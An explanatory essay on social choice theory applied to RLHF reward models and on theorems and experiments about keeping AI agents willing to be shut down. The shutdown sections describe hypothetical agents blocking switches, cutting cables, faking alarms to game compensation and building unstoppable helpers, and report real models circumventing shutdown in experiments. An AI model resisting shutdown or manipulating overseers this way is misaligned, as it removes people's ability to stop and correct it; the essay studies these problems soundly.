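Suppose three neighbors can afford one improvement to their street, and rank the options from best to worst:

- Ann: trees, benches, lights
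- Ben: benches, lights, trees
- Cara: lights, trees, benches

Ann and Cara prefer trees to benches, Ann and Ben prefer benches to lights, and Ben and Cara prefer lights to trees. Whichever option the street gets, two of the three neighbors would prefer the same alternative. Each neighbor's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

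### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting rules have problems too. A rule, in Arrow's sense, takes everyone's ranking of the options and returns one ranking for the whole group, possibly with ties. In their usual modern form, Arrow's conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- Transitivity: if the group ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z*, it ranks *x* above *z*.
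- Unanimity, or Pareto: if everyone ranks *x* above *y*, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the group ranks *x* against *y* depends only on how each person ranks *x* against *y*.
- No dictator: there is no single voter whose preferences always become the group's.

With at least three options and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting, for example, meets all of them except transitivity.

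The proof uses decisive coalitions, meaning sets of voters who get one option ranked above another whenever they all prefer it, whichever two options are compared. A coalition is decisive if it prevails on even one pair when everyone else disagrees. To see why, suppose a coalition gets *x* ranked above *y* although everyone else ranks *y* above *x*. Take two more options, *a* and *b*. Suppose the coalition's members rank the four options *a*, *x*, *y*, *b*, and everyone else ranks *a* above *x* and *y* above both *x* and *b*. By unanimity, the group ranks *a* above *x* and *y* above *b*. The coalition gets *x* above *y*, so by transitivity the group ranks *a* above *b*. We didn't fix how the other voters rank *a* against *b*, so by independence the coalition gets *a* above *b* whenever all its members prefer it. A similar argument covers pairs that include *x* or *y*.

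The coalition of all voters is decisive, by unanimity. We can split any decisive coalition of two or more people into two parts and give the first part Ann's ranking, the second part Ben's, and everyone outside the coalition Cara's. Both parts put benches above lights, so the group does too. If the group also puts trees above lights, only the first part wanted that, so the first part is decisive. If it doesn't, the group ranks lights at least as high as trees, and since it puts benches above lights, it also puts benches above trees. Only the second part wanted that, so the second part is decisive. Either way there is a smaller decisive coalition, and we can keep splitting until it has one member, who is a dictator.

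### Dropping a condition

By 1948, Duncan Black had found a case where majority voting works. If the neighbors were choosing how much to spend, each might have a favorite amount and like other amounts less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. If all the voters have them and the number of voters is odd, the middle voter's favorite amount beats every other amount, and there are no cycles. This gives up unrestricted domain, so it helps only if people's preferences have this shape, and they may not, even for amounts of money. A parent who will pay for private school unless the public school is excellent may prefer high spending on public schools, then low, then medium. One such parent and two single-peaked voters can produce a cycle.

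Another option is to have people score the choices to show how strongly they feel. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that scores alone don't escape the theorem. If nobody can tell whether Ann's "8 out of 10" means as much as Ben's, the scores are no more useful than rankings. Adding up scores works only if one person's gain can be compared with another's, and it gives everyone a reason to exaggerate.

Many real rules drop independence instead. In the Borda count, an option gets one point from each voter for every option ranked below it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red wins with 7 points, while blue gets 6 and green 2. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two, so including the last-place option changes the winner.

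The rule can also use chance, which also helped computers reach agreement. The simplest lottery is random dictatorship, which draws one ballot at random and follows it. Each draw gives a transitive ranking that respects unanimity and independence, and no voter is the dictator every time. But if 1% of voters rank a terrible option first, the rule chooses that option 1% of the time.

Maximal lotteries make better use of majorities. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, credit Germain Kreweras with the idea and Peter Fishburn with developing it. Let *M*(*x*, *y*) be the share of voters who prefer *x* to *y* minus the share who prefer *y* to *x*. A maximal lottery gives each option a probability *p*(*x*) such that, for every option *y*,

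the sum over *x* of *p*(*x*) × *M*(*x*, *y*) is at least 0.

In other words, no option beats the lottery on average. For Ann, Ben and Cara, every majority is two to one, so each *M* is 1/3 or −1/3. Against trees, the lottery gains 1/3 when it draws lights and loses 1/3 when it draws benches, so lights must be at least as likely as benches. The same comparison against benches shows that trees must be at least as likely as lights, and against lights, that benches must be at least as likely as trees. The three probabilities must therefore be equal, so each is 1/3.

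The probabilities differ when the majorities are uneven. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, gives an example in which 30% of people rank three options X, Y, Z, 45% rank them Y, Z, X, and 25% rank them Z, X, Y. X beats Y by 10 percentage points, Y beats Z by 50, and Z beats X by 40. The maximal lottery picks X with probability 50%, Y with 40%, and Z with 10%.

### How elections cope

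Two ordinary voting rules disagree about this example. If the option with the most first choices wins, it is Y. In an instant runoff, Z has the fewest first choices and drops out, its supporters' votes go to X, and X wins with 55%. (Mishra gives the two winners the other way round.)

Y's supporters, who make up 45% of voters, can change the runoff by lying. If enough of them to make up 6% of all voters put Z first, X comes last with 30% and drops out, and Y easily beats Z. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any voting rule that doesn't use chance and lets at least three options win either has a dictator or sometimes lets a voter do better by voting dishonestly. Gibbard later showed that drawing a ballot at random is essentially the only lottery that never rewards dishonest voting and never picks an option that everyone ranks below some other.

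Countries hold elections despite these problems. Tactical voting like that of Y's supporters requires good information about how others will vote, and parties often narrow the choice to two serious candidates, between whom majority voting works well. The rule does sometimes produce an odd winner. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, the ballots showed that Nick Begich would have beaten either rival in a two-way race, but he had the fewest first choices and was eliminated first. Most voters accept such results because they knew the rule beforehand and will get another election.

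### Claims that the theorems block alignment

Companies train language models on many people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The company uses these choices to train a reward model, which scores any response, and then trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. When annotators disagree about values, the reward model combines their preferences, as a voting rule does.

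Mishra applies Arrow's theorem to this process and concludes that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating every annotator equally. The theorem doesn't show this, because the Borda count and many other rules treat all voters equally. These rules violate independence, which Mishra assumes. Mishra's suggestion that companies publish the rule they use is sensible, because many rules look fair and they give different results.

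Mishra's second argument uses a theorem of Sen's about personal rights. In Sen's example, Prude, Lewd or nobody will read the only copy of a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides whether he reads it, "nobody reads it" beats "Prude reads it", and "Lewd reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the combined ranking is a cycle. Mishra infers that a democratically trained model must violate some users' private preferences and that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible".

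This assumes one outcome for everybody. Sen's simplest example of a private matter is the color of one's own walls, and neighbors can choose different colors. A chatbot can likewise avoid a certain kind of joke with one user and tell it to another. The conflict remains only where people care about what others do in private. In those cases, a developer can reasonably let users decide for themselves, even if everyone involved would prefer some other arrangement. Mishra's example, about three statements on a political party, produces no conflict because one of the two annotators' rankings meets every requirement.

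Großmann cites an earlier argument by the computer scientist Peter Eckersley that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. Eckersley drew mainly on theorems about comparing whole populations. The best-known problem of this kind comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It starts with a million people who have excellent lives. Adding another million whose lives are less good but still worth living seems to make things no worse. Making all two million equally well off, at a level above the new average, seems an improvement. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Most people consider that worse than the original million, so one person's judgments can form a cycle like Condorcet's.

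The argument assumes that an AI system's objective puts all outcomes in one complete order. Eckersley proposed giving the system an uncertain objective instead, either an incomplete ranking or a probability for each possible ranking. The impossibility result then sets a minimum on how uncertain the objective must be. If three judgments can't all be right, their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, so at least one judgment must have a one-third or greater chance of being wrong. In a cycle of a hundred judgments, a 1% chance of being wrong for each is enough.

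This is a version of answering "don't know". If a system averages over its uncertainty to get a single score and maximizes that score, it has a complete ranking again, and the theorem applies to that ranking. The uncertainty helps only if the system sometimes asks someone or leaves things as they are, which it can do only when it has time to wait.

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, takes account of the fact that a company sees only a sample of people's opinions on a sample of issues. Suppose each issue has at least three possible outcomes and the rule may return any ranking of them. Qiu proves that no rule can then meet three conditions with near certainty as the sample grows:

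- it respects unanimity;
- it meets a version of independence;
- it settles on an order for any two outcomes on which the population isn't evenly split.

A second theorem covers models that can't produce every ranking, for example because of tendencies learned in earlier training. It shows that the conditions are impossible to meet when the permitted rankings contain a certain cyclic pattern.

With only two outcomes per issue, there are no irrelevant alternatives, and a majority vote works well on a large enough sample. Qiu counts AI training as an example because annotators compare two responses at a time. But a reward model gives each response a score, so the preferences it represents must be consistent across pairs, and the majority preferences of Ann, Ben and Cara are inconsistent. Qiu's majority vote would choose the consistent set of preferences that matches the most labels, which means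 overruling the majority on one pair.

### Preference training as a Borda count

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* warns that the well-known theorems do not apply directly to preference training because it differs from elections. The rule that the training actually follows is therefore worth examining.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* is

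1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))),

where *r* is the score. Training adjusts the scores to fit the annotators' choices. Suppose there is unlimited data and each response can have any score. Halpern and colleagues show that the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its real one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how often they win against a randomly chosen alternative. That is the Borda count. Ernst Zermelo published the underlying equation in 1929, in a paper on ranking the players in a tournament.

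In the color example, red wins 70% of its comparisons, blue 60% and green 20%, so training favors red. This is arguably reasonable, because nobody ranks red last, while two people rank blue last. The Borda count tends to pick compromises of this kind, and critics object that this favors bland answers.

The influence of green is harder to defend. Suppose red and blue are two answers to a political question, and green is a clumsier wording of red. Everyone ranks green just below red, yet adding green makes red win when it would otherwise lose. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. It works, but someone has to choose how to measure similarity.

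A real reward model can't learn each response's score independently, because it must also score responses that nobody has compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studied models that describe each response by a list of numbers and compute its score as a weighted sum of those numbers. It proved that the usual training methods can then violate unanimity, which the Borda count respects.

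A simplified version of their example shows how. Suppose the two numbers measure detail and warmth. Response A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. Most annotators care mainly about warmth and a little about detail, so they rank A, B, C. The others care only about having less detail, so they rank C, B, A. The Bradley–Terry formula fits these rankings best with evenly spaced scores, with A on top. Detail alone produces such scores, so training gives it all the weight and warmth none. Now add a response that is slightly warmer and slightly less detailed than C. The majority prefers it to C for its warmth, and the minority for its lack of detail, but the reward model gives it a lower score than C.

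The same training can also violate pairwise majority consistency, which requires the model to rank every pair as the majority does whenever the majority's verdicts form a ranking that the model can represent. Ge and colleagues found that training on majority verdicts fixes this, but no weighted-sum model that uses only those verdicts can guarantee unanimity. They designed a rule that satisfies both conditions. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that can still go there without violating unanimity and chooses the one that wins the most majority contests. They stress that their results are theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing training. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) has since tested a related algorithm on real and synthetic data, where it violated the two conditions less often than standard training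 did.

### When the majority gets its way

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, asked why preference training works well in practice if it breaks such basic rules. They found that when each comparison has only one label, preference training does choose a response that beats every other, if there is one, because a response's average win rate is then the share of its rivals that it beats. A company that collects several labels for a comparison can get the same effect by replacing them with the majority's choice. In the color example, blue beats both rivals, so it would then come first.

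The two cases differ more than they seem to, because when only one annotator labels each comparison, that person's choice counts as the majority. Two of the five people prefer red to blue, so an annotator chosen at random has a 40% chance of favoring red. The theorem guarantees that training follows the labels, but the labels may not reflect what most people think.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that, apart from ties, a reward model's scores can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycles. In a simulation with three responses, about 6% of the possible mixes of opinion produced a cycle. If three or more annotators draw their rankings at random from a certain family of distributions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.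 This result is weak evidence about how often cycles occur on prompts where most people agree for good reasons, such as a request to add two numbers.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that doesn't need scores, Nash learning from human feedback. It trains a model to do as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

choose *π* to maximize the minimum over *π*′ of *P*(*π* beats *π*′).

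Here *π* and *π*′ are ways of answering, and *P* is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first one's answer. For a single prompt and without further constraints, the result is the maximal lottery. If one response beats every other, the model always gives it. Liu and colleagues show that otherwise the model mixes at least three responses. Mixing preserves some variety of opinion in answers to political questions, but two patients who ask the same question about a medicine may get different advice.

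### What comparisons leave out

Both methods can follow the majority and still serve people badly, because a comparison doesn't show how much more a user values one response than the other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much users can lose. It assumes that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that users tend to choose the more valuable response, more reliably when the difference is large. The parameter *β* measures how reliable they are. At *β* = 5, users choose a response that is better by 0.1 about 62% of the time, and one that is better by 1 more than 99% of the time.

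Suppose response X is worth 0.1 to 81% of users and nothing to the other 19%, while response Y is worth 1 to that 19% and nothing to everyone else. X wins 50.5% of the comparisons, so both standard training and Nash learning select it. But X's average value is only 0.081, compared with 0.19 for Y.

Gölz and colleagues call the ratio of the best possible average to the achieved one the distortion, which is about 2.3 here. They proved that if each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below roughly *β*/2. Nash learning achieves this limit, while the worst case for standard training is at least about *β*, twice as high. In practice, companies also keep the trained model close to an earlier version. Nash learning's guarantee still holds then, but the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with *β*, or without limit, depending on how the company chooses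 the pairs to compare.

These are worst-case results, so typical losses may be much smaller. The guarantees get worse as users become more reliable, because hesitation shows that a choice matters little to someone, and reliable users hesitate less. More information would help. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each annotator can be enough, under certain conditions, to work out what kinds of people there are and how strongly they feel. The time people take to choose also provides some of this information.

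### Agreeing on a procedure

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling proposed in 2025 that developers align AI with principles that come from a fair process, instead of looking for the correct combination of everyone's values. Großmann finds their proposal more plausible than assuming one correct value system, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process.

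That is true, and if the process includes a vote among several sets of principles, Arrow's theorem applies to the vote. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written principles that some companies already use in training. But the new problem may be easier. People who disagree about taxes often agree to hold an election. Similarly, the parties in the Shoshone National Forest accepted a land-use plan without agreeing on the best use of the land. A fair process gives the losers a reason to accept the result, though this reason is weak for people who had no part in the process, such as users in other countries.

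### Whether safety needs a perfect rule

Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out a safety requirement that an AI system never do anything nearly everyone rejects, such as helping to start an epidemic. For each kind of action, a company could ask people whether they would rather the system refused, and forbid the action if at least 95% say yes. No cycle can arise because each question has only two answers, and the system always has a permitted option because it may always refuse. The company doesn't have to rank the remaining actions or pick the best one. Picking a best action without ranking the rest wouldn't be enough to escape impossibility results, because, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes, a similar theorem covers rules that only pick winners.

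Conversely, a rule can meet many of the conditions and still be dangerous. If one person in 100,000 wanted an epidemic, a system that made a billion decisions, each by following a person picked at random, would follow someone who wanted an epidemic about 10,000 times.

Nash learning is much safer, since it never gives a response that loses to every other. But it can still choose an action that nearly everyone would rather it refused. Suppose the system can refuse a request or do X or Z, and people's rankings are:

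- 49.5%: refuse, X, Z
- 49.5%: Z, refuse, X
- 1%: X, Z, refuse

Here 99% would rather the system refused than did X. But X narrowly beats Z, and Z narrowly beats refusing, so the preferences form a cycle. The maximal lottery chooses Z 98% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, so the system would do X once in every hundred requests. A company can prevent this by applying the veto first and using Nash learning only for the actions that remain.

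The veto is a weak protection for minorities. If 90% of people accept an action that ruins the other 10%, a rule that forbids only what 95% of people reject doesn't stop it, and a lower threshold would forbid many things that large numbers of people want. Minorities need rights that don't depend on a vote. The company also has to find out what people would reject, which is difficult even when only one person is involved. And no voting rule can help the system recognize a forbidden action when someone asks for it in harmless-looking pieces.

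## Theorems about keeping an AI system willing to be shut down

Even a company that decides carefully what its AI system may do will want a way to stop the system if something goes wrong. An off switch is enough if the system can't interfere with it. But a system that can run code, copy itself or talk to its operators may be able to keep them from using the switch, and whether it does depends on its goals.

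Suppose a robot sorting parcels in a warehouse gets 10 points for finishing the job. It can leave its off switch alone, block it, or provoke the staff into pressing it. The table shows the robot's average score for each choice, depending on how many points it gets for being shut down.

| Choice | Chance of shutdown | Shutdown pays 0 | Shutdown pays 20 | Shutdown pays 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50% | 5 | 15 | 10 |
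| Block the switch | 10% | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Provoke the staff | 90% | 1 | 19 | 10 |

The robot does best by blocking the switch if shutdown gives it no reward, and by getting itself shut down if the reward is 20. It has no reason to interfere only if the reward is exactly 10. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case of shutdown-seeking, in which an agent loses points everywhere except in shutdown and so goes directly there. Such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

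### Compensation for being stopped

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with people who try to correct it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions. A corrigible system:

- tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as an off switch, if they break;
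- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) paraphrases a more formal version, in which the system must also not cause its own shutdown and must pursue its ordinary goal the rest of the time.

Soares and colleagues examined utility indifference, a proposal from their co-author Stuart Armstrong. When someone shuts the robot down, it receives the points it would have expected to earn by carrying on, as in the last column of the table.

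As they recognized, this doesn't meet their conditions, because the robot has no reason to protect the switch. If the switch's cable is in its way and going around it would lose the robot a tenth of a point, the robot cuts the cable, because its expected score is 10 points with or without a working switch. For the same reason, it would build a helper with no off switch if leaving out the switch saved it a fraction of a point.

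The compensation can also reward manipulation. Suppose the robot's work is worth 10 points on good days and 2 on bad days, which are equally common, so it averages 6. If it sounds a false alarm on every bad day to make the staff shut it down, it completes work only on good days. The compensation is based on completed work, so it rises to 10, and the robot averages 10. This is called "managing the news". Designers can prevent it by calculating the compensation as if someone had disconnected the switch. But the robot then plans as if nobody will ever press the switch, and makes no preparations to stop safely.

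In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. The proof covers a large set of "non-hostile universes", but a strong enough attacker could still break the layer.

### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wanted to know whether the problem goes beyond agents that maximize points. In Thornley (2024), *The shutdown problem*, an agent simply has preferences, and if it prefers one available action to another, it reliably doesn't choose the second. The first theorem concerns choices like the robot's, in which each action changes only the chance of a shutdown. It assumes that:

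- the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it cares about what happens, but not about whether it tampered with the switch;
- it doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally;
- its preferences are transitive;
- it prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of *X* and a lower chance of *Y*.

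An agent that meets these conditions will reliably block the shutdown switch if it prefers to keep running, and will reliably cause its own shutdown if it prefers to be shut down.

The second theorem shows how often a useful agent will have such a preference. It adds completeness, the condition that for any two options the agent either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. A trajectory is everything that happens until the agent is shut down, and the agent can discover from zero to five facts in either a short trajectory or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among trajectories of the same length. If it ranks a short trajectory with three facts equal to a long one with two, it must prefer a long one with three to both of them. So it can rank each short trajectory equal to at most one long one. The agent therefore has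 a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory.

According to the third theorem, a patient agent will also give something up to act on these preferences, and a more patient agent will give up more. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today, so it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101.

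Thornley looked for a condition that designers could drop. An agent that doesn't think ahead or care about better chances would be useless, so those conditions have to stay. Utility indifference drops the first condition, but it has the problems described above. Designers could also train an agent to dislike tampering, but an agent can tamper by hiding its behavior, making threats, building a decoy switch or copying itself. Nobody knows how to tell whether training has produced a general dislike of tampering or only a dislike of the methods it covered. The dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. The remaining condition to drop is completeness, which produces the 30 preferences.

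Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when people ask an agent to stop. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it obeys. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction, but it assumes that the agent respects people's wishes, and people want an off switch mainly in case training has failed to make it do so.

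Experiments on real models give some support to both sides. Thorstad discusses one by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the instructions told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that resistance disappeared in three leading models if the instructions also explained how to let the shutdown happen. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions. None of the tasks involved serious harm, so the experiments don't show how a model with a strong reason to continue would behave.

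### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping completeness. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four when both trajectories are short or both are long. But it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, even when the short one has five facts and the long one has none.

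Being unable to choose between two options is different from ranking them equally. Someone who can't choose between a career in law and one in music probably still won't be able to if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they valued the two careers exactly equally, they would choose law for the extra $100.

In this work, an agent with no preference between options chooses at random. If it can choose between trajectories of two lengths, it picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length. An agent that chooses at random whether to delay its own shutdown is not very reassuring, but most real actions leave some chance of both an early and a late shutdown. For such actions, Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply a rule called Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent compares how well two actions would turn out for each possible length, adds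 up the results, and ignores how likely each action makes each length.

Suppose a delivery robot will be shut down either at noon or in the evening. If it leaves its switch alone, the two times are equally likely, and it delivers 10 parcels by noon or 20 by evening. If it spends time blocking the switch, the chance of a noon shutdown falls to 5%, but it delivers only 8 parcels by noon or 18 by evening. Blocking the switch raises the average number of parcels from 15 to 17.5, so an ordinary agent would do it. A neutral agent chooses as if nothing it did could change when it will be shut down. It adds the parcels for the two shutdown times, compares 10 + 20 = 30 with 8 + 18 = 26, and leaves the switch alone.

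The robot would still cut the cable if doing so saved it enough time to deliver 11 parcels by noon or 21 by evening. A neutral agent won't accept a worse result either to become unstoppable or to stay stoppable. Thornley's goal is narrower than that of Soares and colleagues, since it doesn't require an agent to repair its switch, but people who want to be able to stop a system need a switch that works.

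The same gap affects any helpers the agent builds. A comment published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST by itself guarantees nothing about them, but argues that the easiest helper to make is a copy, which would also be neutral. It adds that a neutral agent won't give anything up to build other helpers secretly, so people would probably notice them. This is plausible, but it doesn't cover cases where the agent can keep helpers secret without a sacrifice.

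### Training for neutrality

To train such agents, researchers let one play the same small game many times without remembering earlier rounds. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Its reward for a coin of value *c* is

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*,

where *i* is the number of the round, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, *k* is the number of possible lengths, and *m* is the most it could collect in a game of this length. The constant *λ* is 0.9. Dividing by *m* makes the best short game worth as much as the best long one. The first factor penalizes repetition. With two lengths, an agent that plays the long game in all 32 rounds gets only about a fifth of the normal reward in the last one. It can't take turns between the lengths because it doesn't remember what it chose, so the best policy is to toss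 a coin.

The first test, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used simple agents on a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. The networks collected about three quarters of the coins available for the length they chose. They scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, on a scale where choosing between two lengths with equal probability scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. They collected 11% more of the available coins than networks trained on ordinary rewards with one training algorithm, and 18% more with another. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the networks from memorizing the training grids.

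A newer version of the experiments, posted in June 2026, used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training set had 2,048 multiple-choice prompts, each offering a better and a worse option of each length. On 500 new prompts, Qwen's average probability of choosing the longer option fell from 99.5% to 49%, and Llama's from 79% to 50%. Both models almost always avoided the worse options.

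The researchers then gave the models 500 prompts of a kind absent from the training. A model could make a late shutdown more likely, but it would then score less whether the shutdown came early or late, like the delivery robot. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports these results:

| Model | Average probability of interfering, before and after training | Prompts on which interfering was the likeliest choice, before and after |
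|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62%, 30% | 59%, 1% |
| Llama | 42%, 23% | 53%, 0% |

A perfectly neutral agent would never give up anything to interfere with shutdown. The trained models almost never interfere if they always take their most likely choice, but chatbots usually pick at random according to the probability the model gives each choice. A model with a 30% chance of interfering on each occasion has a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten occasions, if the occasions are independent.

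On further prompts, Qwen mostly followed the theory. It interfered when that improved its score for each length, and was nearly indifferent when interfering left those scores unchanged. Llama became reluctant to interfere even when interfering would have helped it. The researchers count this as overgeneralizing, but it may be safer, because a robot with Llama's reluctance would be less likely to cut the cable.

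### Competence, exploitation and new situations

Thorstad argues that neutrality makes agents less useful. In Thorstad's example, a game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect more coins. A neutral agent presses the button half the time, however many coins it could gain. It still gets the maximum score for "usefulness", because the experiments compare the coins it collects only with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins collected would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent that maximized that total would prefer longer games.

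Thornley replies that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense when the time of shutdown is uncertain. Nobody has tested this yet, and the rule can also lead to worse choices in that situation. Suppose the delivery robot can switch to a plan that delivers 12 parcels if it is shut down at noon and 15 if it runs until evening, instead of 10 and 20. If it is 99% likely to be shut down at noon, the new plan is better. A neutral robot still adds up the two outcomes for each plan, compares 27 with 30, and keeps the old one. Designers can give some lengths more weight in advance, but the robot won't adjust those weights when it learns more about when it is likely to be shut down.

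Another objection is that others could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the fact-finding agent has a short trajectory with three facts. It may accept a long trajectory with three facts in exchange, since it has no preference between them. It may then swap that for a short one with two facts, which is worse than what it started with. In Sami Petersen's work on incomplete preferences, which *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes as a complement to Thornley's approach, the agent avoids this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. It then refuses the second swap, but as a result it reliably keeps a long trajectory when someone offers a short one. After enough trades, an agent could behave as if it preferred a later shutdown.

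Dropping completeness leads to another impossibility theorem. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* shows that a common kind of incomplete preference conflicts with two plausible conditions. Under the first, called Independence, adding the same chance of some third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which is better. Under the second, one gamble can be better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than one of the other's. Neutrality+ violates Independence because adding a third outcome can change how well each gamble does for each length.

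The most important doubt is whether neutrality will hold in new situations. It is meant as a backup for when an agent has learned the wrong goals, so it has to hold where other training fails. Thornley expects it to be easier to teach than good values, because the rule is simple and people can see exactly how long a trajectory was, so they can reward the right behavior accurately. In the June experiments, models applied neutrality to a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training. This is some evidence that it will hold, but the models were small and were answering multiple-choice questions.

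### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University keeps completeness but changes what the agent is rewarded for. Nayebi first proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment that contains certain traps. One trap is an action that lets the agent replace its reward with a constant more than twice as large as any it could get without tampering. Other traps are disasters that earn the agent reward.

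Nayebi then proposes five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

The list is short partly because Nayebi had argued in earlier work that aligning AI with a large number of objectives takes too many resources. The agent multiplies its score on each objective by a weight and adds the results. The weights have to differ enough that gains on lower-priority objectives can't make up for a loss on a higher-priority one. If the task is worth between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. Waiting earns 7 points and acting without approval loses 7, a difference of 14. The agent could gain at most 13 points by not waiting (8 for truthfulness, 3 for reversibility and 2 for the task), so it always waits.

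The result is still a single weighted sum, and an agent that maximized it would take the reward-replacing action if it could. So separating the objectives is not how Nayebi avoids the first theorem. The design works because the sum rewards the right behavior and the game used in the proof doesn't include the reward-replacing action.

Nayebi proves that in a game with one round, the best policy always waits for the overseer's decision, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and minimizes irreversible effects. The rules of the game ensure that the agent stops if the overseer refuses. This doesn't guarantee a good result, because an overseer who approves everything will also approve harmful actions. Nayebi also proves that people benefit on average if the overseer refuses whenever acting would be worse than stopping, and if stopping does no harm on average.

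A real agent would have to learn the objectives from data and would get them slightly wrong. In one round, the chance of a violation is at most a constant times the total error, which is the agent's planning error plus four times the error in its learned score. With the weights above, the constant is 7/3, so a total error of 0.01 gives at most a 2.3% chance of a violation. The bound holds only if the error is limited in every possible situation, but tests on sample data usually measure only the average error.

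The guarantee is much weaker over many rounds. The proof requires the agent to care far less about later rounds than about the present one. Nayebi says it can work if each round counts for less than a third as much as the one before, but the theorem's inequalities require less than a ninth. This is because the margin for reversibility is smaller than the fourth weight, while the weights add up to more than four times that weight. A reward three rounds ahead then counts for less than 1/729 of an immediate one. Over ten rounds, the limit on the chance of a violation also includes a factor of more than 400 million, so even a tiny error makes the limit useless. For more patient agents, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards, but a cap also reduces what the agent gains by behaving well. The same conflict between patience and safety appeared in Thornley's third theorem.

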